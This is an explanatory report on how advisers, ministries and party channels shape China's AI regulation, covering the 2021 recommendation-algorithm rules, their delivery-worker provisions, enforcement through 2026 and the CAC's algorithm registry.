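# How expert advice shapes Chinese AI regulation, and how far it helps to forecast it

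## How China makes AI rules and where outside experts come in

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly through binding rules that each cover one use of the technology. Since 2021 it has issued such rules for the algorithms that choose what people see online, for AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and for chatbots. Work on a general AI law began in 2023 and remains unfinished. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted most of the binding texts with advice from law professors, researchers at state academies and ministry institutes, standards engineers and company policy staff. Many of these advisers also publish articles, studies of foreign regulation, and complete draft laws. Officials do most of the drafting in private, so analysts abroad have turned to the published writing for signs of what the regulators will do next. How much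 they can learn from it depends on who drafts the rules, who advises the drafters, and how much of the advice becomes public.

### The ladder of instruments

Chinese AI documents differ considerably in legal weight. The Legislation Law, available in English as China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), is the basic statute on who may issue what. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* gives the resulting order, from highest to lowest, as the constitution, laws, regulations of the State Council (China's cabinet), and rules of single ministries, which rank equally with local legislation.

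Only the legislature, the National People's Congress, and its smaller Standing Committee can pass a law. According to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, a bill is normally reviewed at three sessions, which typically takes six to fourteen months. The AI law also has an earlier stage, since the State Council planned to draft the bill and submit it.

One level down, the State Council issues its own regulations, following the procedure in its *行政法规制定程序条例* (2001, revised 2017). It draws up a legislative plan at the start of each year, and ministries that want a regulation must apply beforehand to have it included. The State Council must also report important regulations on major economic or social reforms to the party leadership. Regulations at this level are usually called *tiaoli* (条例), a name ministries may not use for their own rules, so the title often shows which level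 a rule belongs to.

The next level is the departmental rule, a binding regulation that one or more ministries issue, usually under the name "provisions" or "measures". Almost all of China's AI regulation comes from ministries, the CAC and the economic planners, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wrote after the US-China summit of May 2026. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), which amended the procedure for such rules, bars a ministry from adding to people's duties, cutting their rights or enlarging its own powers without a basis in a law or an act of the State Council. Qiao-Franco and van Beek, in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (2025), identify the basis for the AI rules as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and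 the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. An adviser who wants a new kind of legal duty that no existing statute supports therefore has to persuade a body above the CAC, which will probably take longer.

Official frameworks are not binding, and most national standards on AI are only recommendations. China's Standardization Law also provides for mandatory standards, such as the 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), writes most of the standards and frameworks that matter for AI safety. Even a recommended standard can have practical effect, because the CAC requires companies to file certain models in its algorithm registry and uses technical standards to set the tests. Frameworks are less specific. For example, TC260's AI Safety Governance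 Framework of September 2024 lists risks and possible responses in general terms.

Party and cabinet strategy papers don't fit neatly into this hierarchy. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the State Council's AI strategies "wish lists" because they set goals but give few instructions. Yet in December 2020 the party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a five-year outline of legal work, and the CAC issued binding rules on both within two years. A line in a party outline may therefore be more useful for forecasting than its legal status suggests.

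### The ministries

The CAC dates from 2014 and is both a government agency and a party organ. It is the office of a party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Its main job has always been controlling online content, which explains why China's first algorithm rules dealt with news feeds.

Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this, but it shows in the signatures on key rules, where the NDRC has been listed second since mid-2023.

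The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI. It also co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) helped lead work on the 2017 national AI plan and the early ethics principles, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has concentrated on science strategy and on advising the party leadership. The State Council ranks above all of these bodies. It issues the national AI plans and sends draft laws to the National People's Congress, which has the final vote.

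Qiao-Franco and van Beek say that MOST and MIIT prefer looser rules and the CAC stricter ones. In their account, public backlash against some uses of AI strengthens the CAC, while competition with the United States strengthens the other two. They expected MOST and MIIT to gain influence, and Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, also thought that MOST's profile might rise. By 2026, however, MOST's part in domestic regulation had become largely indirect, and MIIT had taken the lead on the ethics-review rule that MOST had pushed for. The CAC had widened its interests from content to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of human control. Careful observers had therefore misjudged the prospects of at least one ministry, MOST, within a few years. Such errors make it harder to tell which experts will have influence, because the office that drafts a rule also chooses which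 experts to consult.

### The advisers

The people these ministries consult work in roughly five kinds of institution. State academies are the largest. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) are affiliated with the State Council and resemble universities. The lawyers who published a model AI law in 2023 work at CASS, as does Sun Ping, a sociologist who studies delivery workers.

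Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue Lan and Liang Zheng work, has written reports on how other countries govern algorithms and what China might learn from them. Zhang Linghan, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, is prominent in discussions of AI legislation.

Ministry think tanks are closer to policymakers. The most important one for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to MIIT but has worked closely with the CAC. CAICT also runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and agencies that several ministries set up in 2017.

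Engineers and company staff serve alongside officials on standards committees. Qiao-Franco and van Beek list people from SenseTime, Tencent, Ant Financial, Xiaomi and iFlyTek among the members of one such committee, TC260. It has since added a working group on AI safety and security, which Sheehan expects to play a key role in addressing risks from the most capable models.

Finally, companies have in-house research institutes that work on policy. The best known is the Tencent Research Institute, whose term "deep synthesis" ended up in the title of the 2022 rules on AI-generated media. Companies also lobby directly.

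These categories are rough, and people move between them. Tsinghua and CAICT staff have sat on MOST's expert committee. CnAISDA, the association China launched in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, consists largely of institutions that were already advising the government.

### How the CAC drafts a rule

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the fullest account of the drafting, following the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis from first complaint to final text. The sequence below fits those two rules, but Sheehan cautions that the CAC does not handle every rule the same way.

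Rule-making begins with a lead bureau, one of more than a dozen in the CAC. The published rule never names the bureau that wrote it, but outsiders can often guess from the office that receives public comments on the draft. By that test, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the two earlier rules, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the later one on chatbots. A bureau head may bring along a circle of trusted experts and lean towards lawyers or engineers.

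The bureau then seeks outside advice through informal conversations, workshops and commissioned reports, because CAC staff know content control well but know less about the technical and legal detail of AI. This can start years before there is a draft. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content, led by CAICT with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. In its first year the committee ran seminars with the big platforms, wrote a pledge for companies to sign, drew up technical requirements for news recommendation and collected examples of deepfake software. The alliance posted slides about this work on its website in 2020, the year before the CAC published its first draft rule on recommendation algorithms. Anyone who read them would have known which technologies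 the CAC would regulate next and some of what officials wanted from those technologies.

Some outside experts only comment, while others, according to Sheehan, write parts of the text. The regulator sometimes forms an official "expert drafting small group" (专家起草小组) and sometimes works with experts informally. It does not always publish the group's membership, though some scholars advertise their role.

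Sheehan estimates that a single rule may involve more than a hundred experts. That figure calls for some caution, because Sheehan's account of the consultations rests largely on interviews with advisers who took part, and they have reasons to remember their role as important. Officials can also consult experts without following their advice. With a hundred advisers, almost any clause in the final rule will have had an earlier advocate, as will many clauses that were dropped. Finding a scholar who once proposed an adopted provision is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it seems.

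The bureau sends its draft first to the other bureaus of the CAC, then to other ministries and agencies with a stake in the subject. After both rounds, the CAC publishes the draft, usually under its own name alone, and invites comments from companies, experts and the public. It then revises the draft and sends it to the ministries again. Some of them sign the final version, which gives them a reason to help enforce it.

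That second round can change a rule's content. The market regulator was not a party to the August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms, but it signed the December version, which contained a new clause against using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for the clause. A forecaster would have had little reason to expect it from reading only AI scholars, but might have expected it after following that year's antitrust campaign.

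The public part of the process is short. The final rule on recommendation algorithms came four months after the draft, and the one on deep synthesis ten months after. The work before the draft takes much longer, and experts have the most room to affect the outcome during that stage.

### Internal reports and written instructions

A second route for advice bypasses the drafting bureau. Scholars, think tanks and state media write internal reports, called *neican* (内参), for leaders only. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, a translated essay by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, describes how these reports reach the top without climbing the bureaucracy step by step. A leader who finds one interesting may write comments on it, called *pishi* (批示), or written instructions. China Media Project's *Written Comments* explains that the leader may express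 an attitude, approve a course of action or name the office that should handle the matter, which then gets priority. Tsai's *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model* (2015) presents the combination of reports and comments as a distinct way of making policy in an authoritarian state.

*Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao 2022) gives a rare account of how internal reports, or *neican*, reach China's leaders. It draws on interviews with six officials who compile the reports, nine scholars and three university administrators. The present system dates from 1985. Provincial party offices, the Xinhua news agency and selected other bodies send reports every day to the party's central General Office, which edits some of them into classified journals for the leadership. Until about 2010, few scholars outside the party's own institutes had access to this system. One interviewee, whose reports have since drawn several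 Politburo comments, did not know what a *neican* was before 2013. Demand then rose sharply, partly because the General Office ranks local party offices on the reports they supply, and the local offices turned to universities for material.

Zhao and Ke Xiao's *Does academic opinion matter?*, in Melbourne Asia Review, counts 8,878 advisory reports from Chinese universities in 2012 and 44,874 in 2021. Agencies accepted 21,967 of the 2021 reports, but acceptance means only that the university can show that an agency took the report. An official told Zhao that tens of thousands of reports arrive at the General Office each year and that the top leader comments on a few hundred.

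Even a comment on a report may change nothing. One scholar received two comments. The first named an official and a department to act, and ministries quickly began an investigation. The second was a request to send the report to "relevant departments to study", which led to little action.

Scholars have financial and career reasons to keep writing reports for leaders. Some institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan, close to the average annual academic salary in 2018, for a report that earns a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Universities may also count such a comment like an article in a leading journal. Zhao thinks these rewards have made academics more attentive to what leaders want to hear.

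None of these studies is about AI. Qiao-Franco and van Beek list written instructions among the channels open to AI experts but name no AI rule that came out of one. Still, the channel makes expert influence hard to measure from public sources. A scholar may have made a proposal privately a year before publishing it, or may publish it because a contact has let slip that officials like it. And if scholars pick subjects that leaders already care about, their articles will resemble the later rules even where the articles had no effect. This last possibility weakens claims about influence far more than it weakens forecasts, since a forecaster only needs the articles to appear before the rules.

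### The policy funnel

In 2023, Sheehan proposed a four-layer model, the "policy funnel", to make sense of the many actors involved. The top layer is changes in the world that create a demand for policy, such as the release of ChatGPT. In the second layer, Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology determine whether the change counts as a problem and what sort of problem it is. Xi can take over an issue completely, as he did with pandemic lockdowns, but Sheehan sees no sign of that in AI rules. Xi asked in 2018 for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" and left the details to others.

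The third layer is the "world of ideas", where academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what to do. Most published expert writing belongs here. In the fourth layer, ministries and party bodies turn some of those ideas into text, compete over who leads, and bargain over clauses. Sheehan placed most of the activity behind the AI rules up to 2023 in these two layers.

Sheehan hedges the model heavily. He writes that issues "pinball" between the layers rather than passing down through them in order. The weight of each layer varies by subject, each rule has its own particular events behind it, and the process is often ad hoc. Public debate supplies material for policy but does not settle it. In the 2026 guide, Sheehan adds that the internal politics are very hard to understand from outside, and he labels parts of that account informed speculation.

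Another limit comes from the method, which Sheehan calls reverse engineering. Sheehan takes an adopted rule, splits it into its provisions, and traces each one back to where it first appeared. This is a good way to learn where rules come from, but it doesn't show how many proposals were never adopted, because every search starts from an adopted rule. A forecaster has to judge proposals before there is a rule, and so needs to know how often they fail.

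### Advice and praise

Other scholars of Chinese think tanks would doubt that what these experts publish is worth reading. *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec 2024), from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, argues that the party under Xi has pulled think tanks steadily closer since 2013. A central document of 2015 set out a plan for "think tanks with Chinese characteristics". Twenty-nine institutions now have the status of national high-end think tanks, with links to the party's Publicity Department. Private think tanks need an official sponsor and can lose their registration without one, and the authorities forced the liberal Unirule Institute of Economics to close in 2019. Think tanks still advise, but quietly and inside the system, while the party expects them to explain its theories and guide opinion in public. *Think Tanks in China's Foreign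 Policymaking* (Wu 2025) reaches a related view of the foreign policy institutes, finding that they have little political autonomy and a "guided autonomy" in the advice they give.

If that is true of AI too, published expert writing should mostly follow decisions already made, and some of it does. After the CAC rushed out a rule in November 2019 that touched on deepfakes, its website carried an analysis praising the regulator for "conforming to the urgent demands of the broad masses of people". Such commentary is useless for predicting regulation, even when an expert writes it.

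But AI may have been different. The four organisations that MERICS examines closely work on economic strategy, global finance, diplomacy and international outreach, and none specialises in technology regulation. MERICS itself acknowledges that hundreds of smaller think tanks on technical or narrow subjects can still work relatively freely. Sheehan's explanation is that AI policy is technical and new, and ministries and state firms have not had decades to build up interests that they must defend. Sheehan also traced the first two rules and found that some provisions came from outside the state, such as the protections for delivery workers, which go back to sociologists and a magazine article.

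The two accounts can both be right about different parts of a rule. The early AI rules aimed to keep control of what people see online. That aim came from the party, and scholars were not going to change it. Specific definitions and duties were more open to debate, and outsiders did supply material for them. It is less clear whether this room for debate will last. Sheehan noted in 2023 that the range of politically sensitive topics had kept growing under Xi. The most capable AI models now touch on national security and rivalry with the United States, and advice on those subjects may well become more like foreign policy advice, with more of it moving into classified reports.

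Can readers use Chinese experts' published work to predict what an AI rule will contain before the government publishes a draft? If so, which kinds of provision can they predict, from which kinds of adviser, and how far ahead?

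## The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms

A recommendation algorithm decides which news stories, videos or products an app shows to each user. China's rules on these algorithms, which the CAC published as a draft in August 2021 and in final form that December, were its first major binding regulation of AI, although the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in them. Their origins are unusually well documented, which makes them a good first test of how much an outside reader could have foreseen. Articles in the party press foreshadowed some clauses years ahead, but at least one clause goes back to a magazine article whose success nobody could have predicted.

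### The quarrel over Toutiao

Toutiao is a news app launched in 2012 by ByteDance, the company that later made TikTok. An algorithm picks the stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December of that year ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao was a neutral platform that only matched people with content that interested them. He didn't want to teach users values and saw no need for an editor-in-chief. Earlier in 2016, Xi Jinping had demanded that official media serve the party. On December 23 the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, rebutted Zhang's view in an editorial that did not mention Toutiao. It argued that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever.

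Sheehan, whose 2024 study supplies most of this history, searched Chinese state media for "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐). Before late 2016 the phrase appeared once every couple of months, usually in passing. Then the articles became more frequent and more hostile, and the People's Daily website published one attack a day from September 18 to 20, 2017. The first blamed vulgar content on the replacement of human editors by algorithms. The second described readers in an "information cocoon" where they never encountered other views. The third accused Toutiao of copyright abuses and ended by asking companies to discipline themselves and the government to improve its regulations.

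Officials began with punishments. In December 2017 the Beijing branch of the CAC summoned Toutiao's managers for spreading vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later the company replaced its feed of social news with a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's slogans. In January 2018 it held an event at which a senior engineer explained how the algorithm worked, but in March state television accused the app of showing users illegal medical advertisements. In April the CAC made app stores stop downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, for sharing jokes. Zhang apologised in public and promised algorithms that fitted national values better.

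Sheehan grants that some of the complaints were fair, since the app did have problems with copyright, medical advertising and near-pornographic content, but thinks the main cause was control over which stories people see. Editors had always answered to the party for what they put on the front page, and Toutiao had handed that decision to software.

In December 2019 the CAC put this concern into a broad rule on online content. The rule classed content as positive, negative or illegal, and told platforms to tune their personalisation algorithms so that users saw more positive content. Platform staff also had to intervene manually in "hot topics" lists and top searches. Platforms had to respect users' right to make selections, but the CAC did not explain what that right involved.

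The pandemic slowed the work in early 2020. That December, the Central Committee issued its outline of legal work for the years up to 2025, the first party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan reads this as a success for the CAC rather than an order from the top, because the CAC had spent three years making itself the regulator for both subjects and had now got them onto the Central Committee's list. If that is right, a mention in a party outline is mostly a sign that a ministry already has a project under way.

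### The committee's pledge and certificate

In early 2019, the CAC asked the AI Industry Alliance to form the Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会), which CAICT led. The committee chose recommendation algorithms as one of its three subjects for the first year, alongside deepfakes and software for detecting illegal content.

The committee's main product on recommendation was a self-discipline pledge. Companies that signed it promised to keep user data safe, let users choose and promote "a positive and healthy online culture". The committee also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. By 2020 the alliance had turned the news requirements into an official evaluation, with a certificate for "trustworthy intelligent recommendation systems". According to Sheehan, such a certificate does not fully protect a company legally, but it gives some idea of where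 regulation is going and helps the company sell to government buyers.

All three promises in the pledge have counterparts in the 2021 rules. Providers must have systems for protecting personal information (Article 7), let users turn recommendation off (Article 17) and spread "positive energy" (Article 6). The committee's work was a good but imperfect guide to the rules. The finance requirements have no separate counterpart in them, and Sheehan's account of the committee does not mention workers, prices or competition, all of which the CAC later covered.

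The resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the CAC had commissioned the work and its own December 2019 rule already combined positive content with a right to make selections. The engineers may simply have written down what the regulator wanted. They probably contributed by working out what a compliant system would look like, which the CAC could not easily have done alone. Where the ideas came from hardly matters for forecasting, because anyone could read the slides the year before the draft came out. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who headed the committee, took charge of a new alliance committee on AI safety and security in September 2023, so that group's output may be worth reading for the same purpose.

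### The delivery workers

Article 20 of the rules concerns work rather than online content. It applies to companies whose algorithms assign work to people, such as food delivery platforms, and its history starts with sociologists.

By 2020 about six million people delivered meals in Chinese cities, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and fixed the pay for each trip. Competition between the companies pushed delivery times and pay towards the minimum. Many riders were migrants from the countryside without proper contracts or any social safety net. Sociologists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and Central China Normal University, including Sun Ping, had surveyed these riders for years. They described how apps, riders and customers affect each other, and drew on American scholars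 such as Nick Seaver, who studies algorithms as part of culture.

In September 2020 Renwu, a magazine owned by a state publishing house but known for risky pieces, ran a long article titled "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". The reporters drew heavily on this research and added scenes from the street. In one, a rider sees a bus kill another rider who has jumped a red light, and drives on because the order is already late. The article spread very quickly. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators dismissed these changes as shifting the burden onto customers. A television anchor demanded that the companies treat riders as "people, not machines". Newspapers close to different parts of the state proposed different remedies, some for the algorithms and some for the contracts.

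On July 7, 2021, the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month the market regulator and the CAC led seven agencies in issuing guidance on food delivery workers. In the first provision, the agencies told platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate algorithm" when setting delivery times. Other provisions dealt with minimum income and insurance. The draft rules on recommendation algorithms, published on August 27, already included a clause on workers.

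Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the public anger prompted that clause. They may misremember or overstate the role of a famous article, but the dates fit, and the July guidance addresses specific complaints from the article. The CAC also monitors online discussion as part of its job, so it notices public anger quickly. However, Xi was campaigning for "common prosperity" at the time, and the state was cracking down on large platforms for several reasons, so the clause might have been written without the article. Most likely the campaign made officials willing to act against platforms, and the article drew their attention to riders.

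Sympathy for riders did not extend to those who organised. Police often detained strike leaders in these years. In early 2021 the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser, shortly after an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages.

As far as Sheehan's history shows, no scholar proposed the clause. The sociologists showed that the harm existed, the journalists made millions of people angry about it, and the ministries wrote the rule to address it. Someone who read only the academic papers would have known about the problem in 2019 but would have had no reason to expect a rule, since scholars describe many harms that ministries never act on.

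### What the rules say

The final rules, titled *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, are dated December 31, 2021 and took effect on March 1, 2022. The CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator signed them. They define algorithmic recommendation broadly, to include personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, content generation and the dispatch systems that assign orders to delivery riders.

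Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations", keep staff who can intervene by hand, and fill front pages and lists of top searches with suitable content. They must audit their algorithms regularly, and may not design them to make users addicted or spend excessively. They may not use algorithms to create fake accounts and fake likes, or to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. They also have special duties towards minors, older people and workers. Providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their details in the new algorithm registry.

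Users have the right to know that an algorithm is choosing for them and roughly how it works. They can turn off recommendations or get ones that ignore their personal characteristics, and they can delete the tags the system has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights, the provider has to explain it. Providers must set up a channel for complaints.

Readers can compare the draft and final rules in English. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated the draft (*Translation*, 2021), and Toner, Creemers and Webster translated the final rules (*Translation*, 2022).

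| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Major effects on a user | User may demand an explanation and a remedy | Provider must explain, with liability under existing law |
| User tags | No discriminatory or biased tags | Ban removed |
| Varied content and transparent ranking | Compulsory | Encouraged |
| Workers | General duty to protect their rights | Duty names pay and rest |
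| Competition | A phrase against self-preferencing and improper competition | Separate article, which adds monopolistic acts and unreasonable limits on other providers |
| Older users | Nothing | Suitable services and protection against fraud |
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

The changes on explanations, tags and ranking all eased the demands on companies. They look like the result of lobbying during the public consultation, which closed on September 26, but Sheehan's history does not discuss them and they may have another cause. The softened clause on varied content is the closest the rules come to addressing the "information cocoon". People's Daily, the party's own newspaper, complained about cocoons in 2017, but the 2021 rules only recommend a remedy, so such a complaint does not guarantee a firm duty.

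Unlike the clause on workers, the competition clause did not follow an outside campaign. Webster, in the notes to the final translation, and Sheehan both say it likely reflects the market regulator's role, which they infer from the list of signatories. The CAC's August draft already banned improper competition and self-preferencing, in half a sentence about manipulating rankings and search results. The market regulator therefore probably widened an existing ban and gave it an article of its own. A careful reader of the draft would have expected the final text to contain something on competition.

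Webster notes that another late addition, a ban on using algorithms to generate fake news, parallels an article in the CAC's 2019 rule on online audio and video. The regulator's older rules were a better guide to this ban than anything the scholars had written.

The penalties are weak. The rules set fines for breaches such as missing audits, fake accounts and failure to offer an off switch, but no fines for breaches of the clauses on workers, prices, competition or front-page content, where Article 32 refers officials to whatever other laws apply. This was a serious gap for riders, because most labour law assumes an employment contract and many riders had none.

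### Who supplied what

The party press supplied the purpose of the rules. The 2016 demand for an editor-in-chief became a duty of manual intervention in the 2019 content rule and then in Article 11 of the 2021 rules. Experts did not originate this demand and could not have stopped it. They helped refine the provisions on user choice, personal data and explanation, where the CAC needed to know what platforms could do. The clause on workers is the strongest case of an idea from outside the state, though outsiders only raised the problem and officials wrote the text. Sheehan attributes the clause on price discrimination to the crackdown on large platforms.

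Forecasters could have predicted some parts of the rules much earlier than others. The People's Daily series came out almost four years before the draft. The committee's slides, posted in 2020, would have given at least eight months' notice of the clauses on choice and data. For the provision on workers, the Renwu article came eleven months before the draft and the State Council's statement only seven weeks before it. The statement was a much safer basis for a forecast, since it showed that the government had decided to act on the algorithms. For provisions further from the CAC's usual business, the notice was shorter, and the useful signals came from other ministries' documents rather than from newspapers and technical committees.

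### Enforcement since 2022

The rules quickly began to affect delivery platforms. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Both companies stressed in their public registry filings that they had relaxed delivery times, and Meituan stated that its system made four estimates of delivery time and used the longest. Sheehan heard that riders' work was still gruelling and precarious.

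Later campaigns suggest that this was correct. In 2025 the party's Social Work Department and other bodies ran a campaign to clean up algorithms at eight large platforms, and in 2026 they extended it to 25, according to a press conference by the department's deputy head, Zhao Shitang, covered by Science and Technology Daily. Platforms also introduced limits on working hours in 2025. Meituan now logs riders off after 12 hours of deliveries. Workers' Daily interviewed one rider, Wan Denghui, whom the system had forced offline more than 200 times in little over a year. He blamed his long days on money worries.

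The CAC's own campaign began in January 2026 with a trial "negative list" of bad algorithm practices at platforms for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and tickets. In February it told 19 platforms to fix the problems on the list, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports that the companies had made 63 changes by May. Several promised to stop allocating orders by a rider's sex, age or past record, and to stop basing prices on customers' browsing history or purchasing power. Platforms had largely ended late-delivery fines. The CAC also complained that some platforms fixed only selected problems or waited for their competitors to move first, and threatened penalties for serious violations.

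The promises on orders and prices restate Articles 20 and 21 in concrete terms four years after those articles took effect, so the original clauses can't have achieved much on their own. Much of the newer work has gone through other channels. In April 2026 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council told platforms to consult trade unions and worker representatives about pay and delivery times, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026). The national trade union federation then organised negotiations over algorithms. By November 10 all 18 leading platforms in freight, ride-hailing, delivery and parcels had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, according to Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026). In a commentary for Science and Technology Daily, Sun Yu adds that Meituan and Taobao's delivery service abolished late fines, but warns that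 the agreements will need monitoring for workers to benefit.

One of the technical fixes relates directly to the scene in the Renwu article. In July 2026 Meituan began to pause the delivery clock in Suzhou while riders waited at red lights, using live data from the traffic police, and in August it brought the feature to parts of Beijing. According to Meituan figures reported by Xinhua, the feature had applied to 4.24 million orders in Beijing by November 5, adding an average of 45 seconds to each. Riders told Xinhua that some lights didn't stop the clock, and that the feature worked only with the platform's own navigation software.

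Two drafts from 2026 would give the protection a stronger legal basis. In July the CAC reopened consultation on an overhaul of the State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services. According to Yicai, a business news outlet, the changes include a new section on "intelligent information services", with limits on recommendation algorithms and protection for platform workers. Both subjects would move from a departmental rule to a State Council regulation, which ranks one level higher.

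On October 8 the labour ministry published its own draft rule on platform workers, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. Platforms would have to explain to workers the basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms of algorithms that affect them, which is almost word for word what the 2021 rules require them to tell users. A human would have to review any decision to ban a worker's account or stop sending orders, except in major public emergencies. The draft also adopts the "moderate algorithm" of the July 2021 guidance, so these five-year-old documents would have been a good starting point for forecasting its contents.

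Law professors quickly commented on the draft, and the newspaper mostly quotes them, including Wang Tianyu of CASS, praising or explaining it. Some scholars also want platforms to consider road closures and real travel distances when they assign orders and judge lateness, and want clearer standards for when a rider may refuse an order without penalty. The ministry has not yet published its final text.

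## The algorithm registry

Few people paid attention to the algorithm registry when the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms created it. Since 2023 the CAC has used it to decide which chatbots companies may release to the public in China, and Sheehan considers it the most consequential feature of the early AI rules. Scholars had proposed something like it years before, but their version would have worked quite differently.

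### Older filing systems

The Chinese word for such a registry is *beian* (备案), usually translated as "filing" or "registration". Sheehan explains that the authorities keep filing systems for construction projects, published books and even the colour of each car. Most collect a name, an organisation and a few facts about the object. Filing gives the government a record, and in principle does not require its permission.

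Filing is a very common regulatory tool. Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, counts about 110 laws and about 270 State Council regulations that involve it. Wang also criticizes "filing-style licensing" (备案式许可), in which officials use a filing duty as a disguised permit. The article appeared in early 2023, a few months before the CAC began using filing this way for chatbots.

Filing on the internet began with non-commercial websites, under an office that later became MIIT, while commercial sites needed a licence. The CAC set up its first filing system in 2019, for blockchain services. Sheehan therefore thinks an algorithm registry was unsurprising. He doesn't think it was inevitable, though, because the government usually creates a registry only when a new rule requires one. Mobile apps, for example, had no formal registry until August 2023.

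### Two possible sources

In 2016 a student died after bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. After a public outcry, the CAC ordered Baidu that May to change how it displayed search results, as Davis (2016) reported in *Chinese search giant's model 'misleading'*. At a forum of internet policy experts on the case, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. Liu argued that without one, neither the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had tampered with results for money. Sheehan found no earlier public call for such a registry.

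The CAC does not seem to have taken up the idea at that point. It issued rules on search engines in June 2016, and Xinhua's *China releases search engine regulation following Baidu scandal* (2016) lists labels for paid results, a limit on their number per page and better checks on advertisers, but no duty to file an algorithm. Liu kept arguing for tighter regulation, and said in a 2019 interview with the newspaper Legal Daily that companies should disclose their algorithms to the public.

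Xu Feng (2019) had the same idea in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, which discussed automated investment advice and argued that algorithms should normally stay secret, with disclosure as the exception. Xu proposed filing and a right to an explanation as substitutes for disclosure, along with review, assessment and testing of algorithms. Xu's proposal is much closer to what the CAC later built than Liu's plan for public oversight is.

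Sheehan's other candidate is New York City. While the CAC was consulting on the recommendation rules, one of the experts pointed to the city's new directory of algorithms. The mayor had ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used to make decisions. The directory gives each algorithm's purpose, roughly how it works and the kinds of data used. One entry describes a "growth model" for assessing teachers, which compares pupils' achievement with projections based on factors such as disability, economic disadvantage and earlier results. The public part of a Chinese filing looks much like an entry in New York's directory, but the Chinese registry covers companies' algorithms, while New York's covers only the government's own.

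The evidence proves neither origin. Liu made the proposal publicly five years before the rules, but Sheehan cites no evidence that anyone at the CAC took it from Liu. The expert mentioned the New York directory in the CAC's consultations, but may have done so after officials had already decided on a registry, as an example of another government doing something similar. The resemblance between the directory and the registry is weak evidence, since almost any filing system requires a name, a purpose and a short description.

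The CAC may also not have needed an outside idea. It had set up a filing system for blockchain two years earlier and could have done the same for algorithms. This is perhaps the most likely explanation, because it only requires officials to repeat something they already knew how to do, but there is no direct evidence for it either.

### What companies file

The 2021 rules require fairly little. Within ten working days of starting a service, a provider must file its details, the type of algorithm, the form and setting of the service, and a self-assessment report on the algorithm's security.

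The registry's user manual, which anyone could download, showed that the CAC wanted more information. Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the manual's screenshots in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*. A company had to name every open-source or self-built dataset it had used to train the algorithm and give the source of each. It also had to state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and upload its security report as a PDF. Other sections had titles such as "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual did not show what they contained. Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry apparently did not give the state direct access to the code, although some observers had assumed it did.

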